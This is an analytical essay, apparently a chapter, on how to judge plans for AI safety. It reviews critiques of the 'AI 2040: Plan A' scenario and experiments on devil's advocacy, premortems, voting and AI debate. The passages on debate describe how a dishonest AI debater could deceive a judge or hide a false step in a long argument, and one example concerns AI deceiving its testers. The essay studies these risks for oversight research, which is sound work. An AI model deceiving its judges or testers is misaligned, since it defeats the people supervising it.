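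In the AI Futures Project's scenario, voters are alarmed about AI by 2028 and presidential candidates are competing to offer dramatic solutions. A reader of the launch post asked why the winner wouldn't simply take over the AI companies, since this would be popular and the government has the legal powers to do it. The reader also doubted that any government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands. Scenario scrutiny is supposed to find incentives that a story ignores, and the project might have caught this one if it had treated the United States as it treated China.

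Criticism changed Kokotajlo's mind about the order of events. He now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. The United States would be more credible because it had already accepted limits at home, and it would be safer even if the talks failed. Chinese companies might catch up slightly in the meantime.

The new order also helps with timing. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, but the deal in the scenario doesn't begin until 2029, so on his own forecast there is an even chance that it would come too late to prevent that. Domestic rules could start sooner, and he thinks limits on how much computing power companies use for AI research are already politically possible.

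### Too many unlikely things

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, reports that when he first read the plan, he thought it needed too many improbable things to go right. He then decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem, and that nobody had a better plan. Mowshowitz replies more generally that every real sequence of events includes some unlikely ones, so a scenario without any would be even less believable.

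Mowshowitz's reply answers objections to a scenario's details, but not objections to the conditions the plan depends on. The critic Kyle Corbitt argued that Canadian voters would refuse to host Chinese data centres. Canada may be very unlikely to host them, but that does little harm to the plan if another country could host them instead, or if remote switches would work. But if governments reject every way of disabling the new data centres, the plan loses its main protection against a collapse.

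It is hard to tell which parts of the plan must happen for it to work. Kokotajlo thinks total research transparency is probably the part least likely to happen. He also pushed hardest for it, while some of his co-authors thought more ordinary auditing would probably be enough. Greenblatt describes verification and very strong transparency as the core of the plan. But another author told a commenter on the reply to Krier that total transparency is not essential and that looser versions would fit the plan. The games that failed after governments limited computing power without transparency suggest that some is needed, though they don't show how much. A reader who thinks total transparency is required should give the plan a considerably lower chance of working than one who thinks a looser version would be enough.

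The authors partly answer the complaint by calling the plan unlikely themselves and by arguing, as Greenblatt does, that a partial or clumsy version would still help. The second claim is important and could be tested by writing more scenarios, each leaving out one major part of the plan.

### What happens if the deal breaks

Plan A lets countries build far more computing power while limiting how they use it to develop AI. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that if the deal collapsed, they could put all of it into an intelligence explosion at once. He calls this the problem of dry tinder. Kokotajlo accepts that countries might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as they would have had without the deal.

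This objection concerns execution, but multiplying the three factors doesn't capture it, because the product only counts futures in which the actors carry out the plan. Suppose governments have adopted the deal, it has a 70% chance of lasting, and the outcome is good 85% of the time if it lasts. If the chance of a good outcome after a collapse is 40%, the total chance of a good outcome is about 72%. If the stored-up computing power cuts that 40% to 10%, the total falls to about 63%, although adoption, execution and sufficiency haven't changed.

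The plan would make the new data centres destructible to guard against this problem. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, asked whether anyone would destroy them when so much of the world economy would depend on them. Kokotajlo agreed that they might not. He described a future American president who believes alignment is nearly solved and allows AI to start improving itself. Other countries think this is probably safe and don't want to wreck their economies over a risk that seems small, so the threat to destroy the data centres fails and everybody has to hope the president is right. Kokotajlo still prefers this to the present race because it would come after several years of slower progress and public research.

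That argument defends Plan A against having no deal, but Davidson's alternative is a different deal. He would restrict the supply of computing power and let algorithms improve, because if the agreement failed, new data centres would take a long time to build. Kokotajlo called this very reasonable and said he would be very happy with such a version. He prefers the original because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and because new kinds of AI are more likely than additional chips to break existing safety methods. Extra computing power would also make it practical to use safe but inefficient methods. Davidson's objection therefore produced a serious rival version of the plan but did not change the plan itself.

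Kokotajlo's point about algorithms is also a problem for his own proposal, because publishing research can't be undone either. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's launch thread argued that open publication would help somebody find an algorithm efficient enough to make ordinary hardware dangerous, and wanted legal limits on sharing such knowledge. Another, under *AI 2040 Plan A* on the Alignment Forum, argued against publication because it is irreversible. The AI Futures Project replies that regulators would ban the most dangerous research, and that companies would invest less in new algorithms if they had to give them away. A third commenter thought the project overstated this disincentive, because being first would still be profitable. The project's explanation of how publication fits with reversibility therefore depends on an economic forecast that might be wrong.

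Plan S, a complete shutdown of AI development, might not avoid the problem either. In the plan as described, chip factories continue to expand slowly, and a commenter pointed out that this too would make the eventual explosion faster.

### Would the outcome be good?

Nate Soares of MIRI called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he doubts it would work as written. He expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that modern methods can't produce a safe superintelligence, and that people would be unlikely to accept it. His objection would apply even if every government kept its promises until 2040.

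Kokotajlo shares much of this worry. He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators mistake a dangerous AI for a safe one and approve it. The plan allows the pause to continue until alignment is solved, and publication would let outside scientists and rival companies challenge a bad safety argument. These measures help if the evidence of danger is clear and somebody is willing to act on it, but they help less if the whole field makes the same mistake, as Soares expects.

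Soares thinks the best thing about attempting Plan A is that it might produce enough evidence to persuade leaders to switch to Plan S. The authors reject Plan S as a starting point mainly because they expect a total ban to fall apart. Kokotajlo says that if he became convinced that governments could keep a stable deal for decades, he would consider this a strong argument for something much more like Plan S. How long such a deal would last is therefore a crux, a question whose answer would bring the two sides closer, and the history of arms control provides some evidence on it. They also disagree about how hard alignment is, but on that question they have little except conflicting expectations.

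Krier fears a different bad outcome. He argues that Plan A would let a small elite decide what research is allowed and give governments tools for repression, such as devices that monitor data centres' network traffic. He thinks the inspections are designed to catch countries that break the deal, and do little to stop governments from abusing their new powers.

The authors had a good answer to part of this. Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies, with no world regulator, and publication lets outsiders check the regulators' reasoning. They also argue that the American government can already see into data centres and block the release of models, so publication would spread power it already has. Kokotajlo adds that without an intelligence explosion, a six-month lead would not be enough for a company or government to dominate its rivals.

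But they also listed several of Krier's criticisms as misrepresentations, though some, as commenters complained, were simply disagreements. For instance, one commenter pointed out that exercising the government's existing powers uses up political capital and may fail in court, so making the same control routine could be a large change. One author conceded that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now, and that this is a drawback for anyone who expects governments to do it badly. The claim about a central planner has therefore been answered, but the dispute over how far to trust governments continues.

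### Disagreement about the premise

Many critics disagree with the scenario's assumptions about AI. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, found the scenario so implausible that he didn't know where to start, because he doesn't believe that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought this disagreement caused most of the dispute. Plan A imposes huge burdens for little benefit if AI remains an ordinary technology, but if superintelligence is possible by 2030, it is naive to assume that doing nothing will go well.

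Buterin suggested agreeing in advance on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Sceptics who don't expect these events could accept this, as could worried people who do. Mowshowitz liked the idea but asked who would make the agreement and who would keep it, since people have ignored many earlier red lines. Agreeing on such events is still a better way to handle this disagreement than adding more detail about 2036, because it would eventually show which side had been wrong.

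One commenter on the reply to Krier firmly expected superintelligence but was sceptical of the proposed plan. Another pointed out that believing in superintelligence doesn't require expecting it to transform the economy extremely fast. James Pethokoukis, an economic commentator, goes further in *Superintelligence soon* (2026), arguing that one plainly absurd premise is enough to discredit a whole scenario, and he finds this scenario's economics weak.

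That standard is too strict, because a mistaken growth forecast needn't affect how inspectors count chips. Mowshowitz thinks slower growth would leave the recommendations largely intact, but he may be underestimating its effect. The authors prefer Plan A to a complete shutdown partly because continuing progress and large payments to citizens would give people a reason to keep the deal. With much less growth, that advantage would shrink.

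### How much the scenario helped

*Selective Optimism*, a critique by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who helped to criticise drafts of the plan, describes the scenario as an optimistic forecast in which readers can't easily tell what the authors want from what they included for realism. The authors pointed readers to a supplement that tries to separate the two, and Kokotajlo admitted that they could have been clearer. His general rule is that the main recommendations are advice and everything else is prediction, but there are exceptions. In the story, the United States pays foreigners a smaller share of the income from AI than it pays its own citizens. The authors recommend paying foreigners something, predict that they would get less than citizens, and would prefer equal shares in the long run.

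This is a serious weakness in a tool for judging plans, because a critic needs to know whether to argue that a step is undesirable or that it is improbable. A planner could fix much of this by labeling each important event as a recommendation, a prediction or an assumption, and by stating whether the plan would still work if the event didn't happen.

Krier also complained that detail can make a story seem more coherent than it is, and that it isn't hard to design a scenario that favours a chosen outcome. The authors replied that it is very hard, because ideas they liked kept contradicting other parts of the story. Both claims can be true, because checking for contradictions removes many bad stories but leaves plenty of consistent ones with opposite endings. In the authors' short scenarios for three of the rival plans, talks with China fail because the United States won't let China verify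 its compliance, whereas in Plan A the United States allows this. The authors can define the plans that way, but much of the difference between the endings then comes from what they decided the United States would do.

The AI Futures Project acknowledged in 2025 that writing a scenario can make its author more confident while parts of the story remain confused, and that people tend to overrate the likelihood of futures they can easily imagine (the simulation heuristic). To guard against this, it recommends using outside reviewers and writing several different scenarios. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, also called for competing scenarios in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), noting that nobody had publicly worked out a rival plan in as much depth. Until somebody does, Plan A's extra detail will distort comparisons in both directions, by giving critics more to attack and sympathetic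 readers more to picture.

The authors estimate a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt Plan A, so they don't seem to have talked themselves into believing it will happen. Their confidence that the plan would be enough if adopted is more worrying. On the Alignment Forum, one author agreed that making AI good enough at philosophy may be very difficult, and wished the group had written and thought about it more carefully. The handover in 2040 relies on that ability, since the authors expect AI to settle moral questions that people haven't. A scenario can pass quickly over a step like this even when it describes the ownership of galaxies in detail.

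There is a fairly good case for using the method to find problems. It revealed the missing verification technology and made the order of events specific enough for critics to improve. There is much less reason to trust it to estimate probabilities. The AI Futures Project supports the method with examples, but hasn't compared the judgements of people who used it with those of people who didn't. A simple experiment would be to give one group of readers only Plan A's policies and the arguments for them, give another group the full scenario as well, and ask both how likely the plan is to succeed. If the second group gave higher odds but couldn't name any additional reasons, the vividness of the story would probably have persuaded them.

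## Appointed opponents, premortems and debates: what experiments found

Organised opposition has a longer experimental record than scenario writing. Since the 1970s, researchers have given groups a decision to make, appointed opponents in some of the groups, and compared the results. Some count people's objections or ask how confident they feel, while others check whether the group chose well. A method can produce more objections and less confidence without improving the choice.

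### Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry

A devil's advocate argues against a proposal regardless of what they believe. The Catholic Church created the role in 1587 to bring out everything negative about candidates for sainthood and ended it in its traditional form in 1983, as the psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In dialectical inquiry, critics list the proposal's assumptions, replace them with opposite ones, build a full counter-plan on those, and debate it against the original. A devil's advocate attacking *AI 2040: Plan A* might argue only that China would cheat. Tom Davidson's proposal to restrict computing power and let algorithms improve is closer to dialectical inquiry, because it reverses Plan A's assumption that letting computing power grow is safer than letting algorithms improve.

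Charles Schwenk pooled the early experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry on decision making*. Many of them included a comparison with the expert approach, in which people receive an expert's recommendation and hear no opposition. Schwenk found that devil's advocacy generally led to better decisions than the expert approach. He could not show the same for dialectical inquiry on ill-structured tasks, where people disagree about the goals, the options and which facts matter. Judging a plan for AI is a task of this kind. Dialectical inquiry might still help with it, but the meta-analysis doesn't show that it does.

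Unopposed advice is also an easy standard to beat. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) used a harder one, groups that talked until they agreed. Groups that used either form of opposition made better recommendations and identified better assumptions than these consensus groups. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to keep working together, which is an advantage if the same people have to carry out the plan. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) found that groups using either form of opposition did significantly better than their average member had done alone, whereas consensus groups did not.

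Researchers disagree about whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy is better. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found that dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the reverse when 25 groups worked on a complex, ill-structured planning task, though the devil's advocacy groups took longer to produce a plan. Devil's advocacy groups whose members all scored low on cognitive complexity (roughly, the ability to consider a question from several angles) made worse recommendations than the others, and their members took part less equally. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that devil's advocacy groups considered more options and chose a better one than groups using dialectical inquiry or unopposed advice.

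A business case usually has no right answer, so a "better" recommendation is one that graders preferred. Hidden-profile tasks, such as Stasser and Titus's choice of a student president, are a stricter test, because one option is best by design and members must pool their facts to find it. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) reported in *Uncovering hidden profiles* that devil's advocacy helped teams choose the best option in such a task but also led to more personal conflict.

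Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies. Devil's advocacy did better in experiments, while dialectical inquiry did better in case and field studies in organisations. The experiments mostly used students and had no real leader, whereas the managers in organisations had a leader and were working on their own strategy. The results may differ because managers are better equipped to write a credible counter-plan. But case studies often lack a comparison group, and executives who have put days into an exercise have a reason to think it worked, so the experiments probably deserve more weight. Dialectical inquiry would also take a great deal of work for a subject like AI, because it would need a counter-plan as detailed as Plan A.

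### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate may not believe any of the objections they raise. Nemeth suspected that this weakens the method, and from 1998 she and her students at Berkeley tested that idea by keeping the arguments the same and changing only why someone made them.

In the first experiment, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should receive. All the participants favoured a low sum, and the messages they saw from the other members were scripted. Some participants saw everyone agree with them. Others saw one member argue for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked that member to play devil's advocate.

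Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides fairly evenly. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their own position than the first group did. Psychologists call this bolstering, and a devil's advocate is meant to have roughly the opposite effect.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tried to make the devil's advocate more effective. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed the same objections in every group. Group members either didn't know the devil's advocate's real opinion, knew that she privately agreed with the majority, or knew that she believed her own objections. These differences had no effect on the results. Only a sincere dissenter, whom nobody had asked to play a role, led people to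 propose more solutions and more creative ones.

Sincere objections may work better partly because they show that someone examined the proposal and came to doubt it. This can't be the full explanation, because participants in one version knew that the devil's advocate shared the doubt and still didn't benefit. In Spirituality & Health, Nemeth argues that people treat a role-player differently because they can't persuade an actor to change position, so they have little reason to engage, and because an actor doesn't show the courage that makes listeners wonder whether they might be wrong. This fits the results, but the experiments didn't test it separately.

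Nemeth's experiments also measured thoughts and ideas, not whether anyone reached the right verdict. Her findings are therefore compatible with Schwenk's. A devil's advocate may be better than no opposition and still be a poor replacement for someone who really disagrees.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found similar results with working adults. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, they put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Some groups' members had all favoured the same option beforehand, while others' had disagreed, and some groups of each kind appointed a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Real disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did, and they found that the groups' confidence was an important part of the explanation.

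Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) measured the choice itself in a later experiment on hiring an airline pilot, reported in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. Students studied partial information about four candidates and stated a preference. The experimenters then formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed about which candidate they preferred.

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
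|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and nobody favoured the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member favoured the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when every member initially favoured a wrong candidate. Groups whose members disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% in groups that agreed from the start. In one group that agreed, the members stated their preferences and chose without mentioning any facts. It made no difference to the choice whether one member dissented or all three favoured different candidates.

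The 62% figure partly reflects the advantage of having a group member who was already right. The rise from 7% to 26% better isolates the effect of disagreement, but only 2 of 28 groups and 12 of 46 chose correctly, a difference that is only just statistically significant. The experimenters also couldn't assign people to groups entirely at random, because they needed particular combinations of preferences. Stasser and Titus had tried something similar in 1985 and found no benefit. Their groups designed to disagree chose correctly 12% of the time, and the others 24%.

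Assigned and sincere dissent may also work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) reports an experiment in which groups repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. Groups whose members disagreed and who also had a devil's advocate were less prone to keep backing a losing choice. Perhaps the role helps members bring doubts they already have into the discussion. An AI company that has spent years on one approach to alignment could find it similarly hard to give up.

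Even a sincere and famous critic may have little influence on the result. After ending the traditional role of devil's advocate, the Church invited Christopher Hitchens, a writer who had called Mother Teresa a fraud, to argue against her sainthood. It heard him and decided his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects he improved the scrutiny anyway. That may be true, but nobody can check how thorough the scrutiny would have been without him.

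### Premortems

A premortem avoids some of these difficulties by giving everyone the critic's role at once. Nobody has to volunteer as the disloyal one, because the exercise begins by supposing that the plan has already failed. The psychologist Gary Klein developed it, and in Klein (2003), in *The Pre‐Mortem*, the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and sees a total, embarrassing disaster. The whole exercise takes about an hour:

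1. The team members make sure that they know the plan.
2. The leader announces that it has failed completely.
3. Each person, working alone, writes down every reason they can think of for the failure.
4. People read out one reason each in turn, starting with the project manager, until the group has a full list.
5. The manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan against the items on the list.

The third step is well designed because people who write before anyone speaks can't copy a senior colleague, and a fact that only one person knows is more likely to reach the group. In one military software project, a previously silent team member said during the premortem that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention, and using it helped save the project.

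In a 1989 experiment, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. They counted the reasons but did not grade them, so the extra reasons may have been real dangers or irrelevant ones. According to Collins in *The premortem*, this experiment is the source of the claim, often made in articles about premortems, that the method makes people 30% better at identifying why things go wrong. Klein's own 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review* also described the result as an increase in people's ability to identify reasons correctly.

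Later experiments tested the full procedure. Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for locking down a campus during an outbreak of H1N1 flu. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. Students then suggested solutions to the problems they had found, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Because the plan was hypothetical, no outcome could show whether students had been too confident at the start or whether their solutions justified the recovery.

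The best evidence about the quality of objections comes from Gallop, Willy and Bischoff's *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2016). They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced it.

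Premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored highly on both, and suggested better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a historical project whose planners had missed some serious problems, and premortem teams were also better at identifying those. This is much stronger evidence than a count of reasons, because the experimenters knew what had gone wrong. Still, 101 people in teams of that size make only about 20 teams, and a torpedo fuse is a narrower problem than a treaty on AI.

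In a field study, 52 army cadets carried out the plans they had examined, which is rare in this research. They worked in teams on six exercises under time pressure, three after a premortem and three after the standard military planning process. After a premortem, teams committed fewer fouls and showed less fixation, and they spent no longer on planning or execution. Two follow-up experiments compared the premortem with asking people to imagine a worst case. In one, with 72 people, the two methods produced about the same number of reasons, but in the other, with 82 people, the premortem produced more. Some of its benefit may therefore come just from making people think about failure.

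Premortems also reduced confidence in other tests. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a plan for responding to a security breach at their university. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence compared with a control group, while imagining success did not change it significantly. In a second experiment, with 43 students, those who did the premortem in groups were no less confident than those who did it alone.

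*Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. A premortem made people less confident, especially compared with imagining a good outcome. But it also made them blame more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and they were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

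An AI company could easily make the same mistake. Its staff might blame an imagined catastrophe on a reckless rival or a slow government, and give less thought to the possibility that they had misread their own safety tests. Participants in these studies judged personal goals and bets, so it is uncertain how far the effect extends to organisations. As a simple precaution, the company could ask separately for causes within its control.

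Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems on government strategy, warn that the results, or even the fact that an exercise took place, can leak to the press or Congress and undermine support. Some participants may also use the exercise to water down a plan in a hopeless effort to remove all risk. They therefore held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. That may help officials speak freely, but outsiders cannot know what the group found or whether anyone acted on it.

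### Debates before a judge

In a premortem, the people who made the plan decide what its weaknesses mean, while in a debate a neutral judge decides. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that debate could help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In their proposal, two systems argue for opposite answers, and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. They hoped that an opponent with the same knowledge could expose a lie more easily than the liar could defend it.

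Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on reading comprehension. Two AI models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story but could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% without any help. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%. Judges also did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which is encouraging because persuasive debaters might be expected to deceive people more effectively.

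In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models to judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic. Debate consistently worked better than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Debate also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but on the other tasks that comparison gave mixed results.

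Much of the benefit in these experiments may therefore have come from getting hidden facts to the judge. Plans for AI sometimes involve hidden facts too, such as how much computing power a company devotes to alignment, and an opponent with access to the company's records could reveal a broken promise. But on the largest questions, such as whether an AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment, neither side has a text containing the answer.

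The models in both experiments are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. Later work came closer to the difficulties of judging plans. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested factual claims about COVID-19, on which judges already had strong opinions. People who heard two AI systems argue opposite sides judged the claims more accurately than people who heard one. The gain was about 15% for judges with mainstream beliefs and about 5% for sceptical judges. Debate can evidently move people who start out wrong, though not very far. This is relevant to AI plans because many of their readers have equally firm views about superintelligence.

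In a long argument, a dishonest debater can also split a false claim into many steps so that the opponent can't find the error. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed letting the opponent assign probabilities to the steps instead of naming the false one. They proved that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as a dishonest one, provided that the argument doesn't depend on very small differences in those probabilities.

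A plan that depends on many conditions, each likely to hold, raises a similar problem. A critic who has to name the condition that will fail loses every time, even if the plan as a whole is more likely to fail than succeed. A fair debate should let the critic argue that the risks add up.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the answers to the judges' questions, so they could measure how often debate led to the truth. Researchers cannot score judges this way on untried plans. The experiments also had the judge choose between one right and one wrong answer, while good plans may be rare. Suppose one plan in ten would work, and a judge is right 76% of the time about both good and bad plans. Out of 1,000 plans, the judge would approve 76 of the 100 good ones and 216 of the 900 bad ones, so only 26% of the approved plans would work. If the judge were right 88% of the time, still only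 45% of the approved plans would work.

### AI models as critics

An AI critic costs little and can't damage its career by objecting to a senior colleague's plan. OpenAI's experiment with summaries, cited in its 2022 plan, was an early sign that such critics could be useful. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. For naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of human experts 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms.

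Code is a favourable case because a reviewer can often run it to see whether a bug is real. Research papers are closer to plans. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang et al., 2023) compared GPT-4's comments with those of human reviewers for Nature journals. About 31% of GPT-4's points matched a given reviewer's, and the overlap between two human reviewers was about 29%. GPT-4 therefore raised many of the points that reviewers raise, but the comparison can't show whether those points were right, or whether GPT-4 identified anything important that the reviewers had missed. Current models would presumably do better on both, but somebody would still have to check their objections one at a time.

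*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested human and AI facilitators in group discussions. In a hidden-profile task, 281 groups of five people each chose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had a facilitator, either a person or GPT-4o, whose job was to hear from everyone and keep track of pros and cons. The AI facilitator got groups to share more information, mainly by drawing out the least active members, but neither kind of facilitator significantly affected the final decision.

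Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a better result with a newer model, GPT-5. They had 138 groups of three choose among candidates for a faculty job. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation and intervened when it judged that this would help. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate when people seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It didn't know which candidate was best. The share of groups that chose correctly rose from 33% without GPT-5 to 57% with it, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

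Most of the groups with AI help heard a devil's advocate, but nearly all their members also saw summaries, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. The researchers also counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the improvement could come from more agreement rather than better judgement. However, the groups that the AI addressed together revealed more privately held facts about the best candidate (2.3 on average, compared with 1.7), which suggests that agreement isn't the whole explanation.

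An AI devil's advocate may be most useful to people with little power. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), researchers gave one to groups that included a junior member. A junior participant felt less isolated, explaining that "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But the effect on decisions was subtle, and another participant thought deciding without the AI would take less energy if the outcome would be the same. Nobody has yet repeated Nemeth's comparison using an AI, so it is unclear whether people bolster their first opinion against an AI they know is playing a part. They have at least as much reason to do so, since they know the AI would have argued the other side if asked.

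### Using these methods on plans for AI

The effects on confidence and on the number of objections are the most likely to hold for AI plans, because they appeared with several kinds of plan and in both students and professionals. Improvements in final choices are less certain to carry over. The clearest ones came in hidden-profile tasks, where group members together already had all the facts they needed and only had to share them. At an AI company, opposition can prompt someone who knows about a failed safety test to mention it, but it can't supply facts that nobody has.

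The premortem experiments with students tested a single plan at a time, so they can't show whether the exercise lowers confidence more for bad plans than for good ones. If a reader gives two AI plans a 70% chance of working and a premortem lowers both to 50%, the reader may be closer to the truth about each but is no better able to choose between them. Lower confidence is also useful only if people were too confident to begin with. Someone who already thinks every plan will fail might become less accurate after a premortem.

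People who publish their plans have little need to appoint a devil's advocate, because they can invite sincere critics to attack a draft. Nate Soares and Séb Krier, for example, both disagree with Plan A, for different reasons. Sincere critics are harder to find inside a company, because staff who disagree strongly enough tend to leave, as Jan Leike left OpenAI and Alex Turner left Google. Those who remain may resemble the groups in the pilot experiment that agreed from the start. Such a company would probably learn more by showing its plan to former employees than by asking a loyal employee to play the critic.

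It helps to ask any critic for objections that others can check. Nemeth's participants were discussing matters of opinion, where it matters a lot whether the speaker seems sincere. A breaker in ARC's game is also playing a role, but a working counterexample damages a proposal just as much if the breaker doesn't believe the proposal will fail. Few objections to an AI treaty are as easy to verify as a counterexample in that game. A premortem or an AI critic can produce dozens of objections to a treaty in an hour, and somebody then has to decide which ones are serious.

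## Voting on plans and on criticisms

Letting readers vote is an easy way to sort a long list of objections. Readers can also vote on the plans themselves, but an upvote can mean many things. Someone who upvotes *AI 2040: Plan A* may think that governments would adopt it, or that it would work if they did. Others may want to live in the world it describes, or may just think it is well written. The vote total doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Votes are evidence about whether a plan would work only if voters are answering that question and are reasonably good at judging it.

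### When a majority is likely to be right

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. In his jury theorem, voters choose between two answers, one of which is right. Each voter has the same probability p of choosing the right one, and they vote independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

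Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n.

| Voters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Nobody knows which column applies to plans for AI, because nobody can compare past votes with results, and it could differ from plan to plan. If a vivid plan has a flaw that most readers miss, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding voters makes a majority more likely to endorse the plan.

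Independence is also hard to get. Suppose 25 voters have all read the same essay about a plan, and such essays are right 60% of the time. Each voter has an even chance of adopting the essay's verdict, and otherwise judges alone and is right 60% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 61% of the time, compared with 85% if they had all judged independently. When the essay is wrong, each voter's chance of being right falls to 30%, so the majority is almost always wrong, and adding a thousand more voters who had read the essay wouldn't help.

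Votes that everyone can see can also start a cascade. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested this on about 100,000 comments on a news site, in an experiment published in 2013. One random upvote on a new comment made the next reader 32% more likely to vote it up and raised its final rating by 25% on average. Readers corrected random downvotes. A site can avoid this problem by hiding the totals until voting closes, but that doesn't remove the influence of an essay that everyone has read.

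### How AI-Plans ranks plans

Kabir Kumar founded AI-Plans, a website meant to collect every plan for AI alignment, with the criticisms of each. Many of the entries are research papers that propose a single method. Kumar thought that judging a plan was hard and could go wrong in many ways, while judging a criticism might be simpler. So users would vote only on criticisms, and the plan with the fewest criticism points would rank first.

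That rule would have favoured plans that nobody had criticised, and the site later began counting strengths too. AI-Plans (2024) told potential funders that users post "strengths" and "vulnerabilities" and vote on them, with more weight given to votes from users who have a better record of upvotes. A plan's score is the total for its strengths minus the total for its vulnerabilities.

Suppose 20 users with equal weight assess two plans, and each of them votes honestly.

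| | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Clearly written: 20; cheap to try: 20; builds on earlier work: 20 | Closes a known gap in testing: 20 |
| Vulnerabilities | Fails as soon as the AI can deceive its testers: 20 | Slow to carry out: 5 |
| Score | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 5 = 15 |

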